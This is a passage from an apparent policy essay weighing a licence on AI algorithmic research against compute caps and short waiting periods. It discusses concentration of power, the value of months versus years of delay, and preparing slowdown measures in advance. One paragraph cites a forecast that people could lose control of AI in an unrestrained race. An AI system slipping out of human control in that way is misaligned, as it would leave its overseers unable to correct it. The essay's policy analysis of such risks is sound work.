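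At these rates, hidden algorithmic progress is a much larger danger than cheaper chips. Companies could add far more computing power by building new data centres throughout the five years, which is the best reason to combine a research licence with a compute cap. The cap would limit how many chips a late discovery could use, but it would help much less against Byrnes's brain-like algorithm. If that algorithm can run on a single graphics card, the world already has an enormous overhang, and waiting makes it only somewhat larger.

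A slower pace could also soften the shock by giving people longer to adapt to the systems they already have, but only if the licence slows research steadily. If a government stops research completely and then gives up, people will have waited and will still face a sudden jump in capabilities.

### Who would hold the power to license

An official who decides which research may go ahead can favour friends, and large companies can shape the rules to keep out small ones. Partly for this reason, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides. They would rule out any new regulator that could easily be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Power can also become concentrated without anybody intending it if only one company can supply what the rules require, as with Sandoz's hold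 over LSD research.

Carlsmith answers that deciding whether a technology is safe enough does not require controlling it. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and several companies still compete to make them. A domestic AI regulator could be separate from AI companies in the same way. He is much more worried about international schemes, since there is no neutral body above the great powers, and a single coalition might end up both setting the limits and owning the most powerful AI. To reduce this risk, he suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

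Going without licensing carries dangers of this kind too. The AI Futures Project expects people to lose control of AI if the race goes on unrestrained. It thinks that even if companies did align their systems, one person or a handful of people would control the world's only superintelligent AI. Whether licensing would make such a concentration of power more or less likely depends on its design. A rule that exempted small projects and applied the same tests to everyone else would spread power more widely than one that let the three largest companies continue and shut down the rest.

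### When months are worth having, and when years are

A delay of a few months can be valuable if people already know how to use it. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, estimates that America's advantage in chips gives it a lead of about seven months over China. It argues that this is long enough to strengthen defences before a new capability, such as hacking, reaches everyone else. Software companies can fix many known weaknesses in seven months, but nobody claims to be able to solve alignment in that time.

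Even so, licensing research is a burdensome way to gain months. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Using their model of AI progress, Lifland and his colleagues estimate that such a rule, applied from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but the rule applies to only a few companies and does not require controlling what anyone studies or publishes. If licensing algorithmic research would gain no more time than that, the waiting period is the better policy.

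The same model suggests why a government might still want to restrict research. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company would keep finding better methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A delay of several years could justify a licence, but only under stricter conditions. The restrictions would have to bind the strongest competitors, or any competitors outside them would have to be years behind. The licence would also need to be combined with a limit on chips, so that the capability did not arrive all at once. Most importantly, safety research would have to keep progressing fast enough to outweigh the harm from waiting. On Carlsmith's figures, that means cutting the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite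 easy for the first few years, while researchers deal with the easier problems, and harder after that.

A licence gains the most time if it starts early, but by Amodei's reasoning the time is most useful late, when there are advanced systems to study. Carlsmith's suggestion of "building the brakes", or preparing the means to slow down before deciding whether to use them, would partly resolve this conflict. A government could define the restricted research, train inspectors and register laboratories now, then tighten the conditions when tests showed that dangerous systems were close. Fist and colleagues also want thresholds agreed in advance, and warn that their preferred kind of slowdown would be impossible to carry out without preparation. If the licence also expired unless legislators renewed it every year or two, they would have to consider each time whether the risk was still falling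 fast enough to justify the delay.
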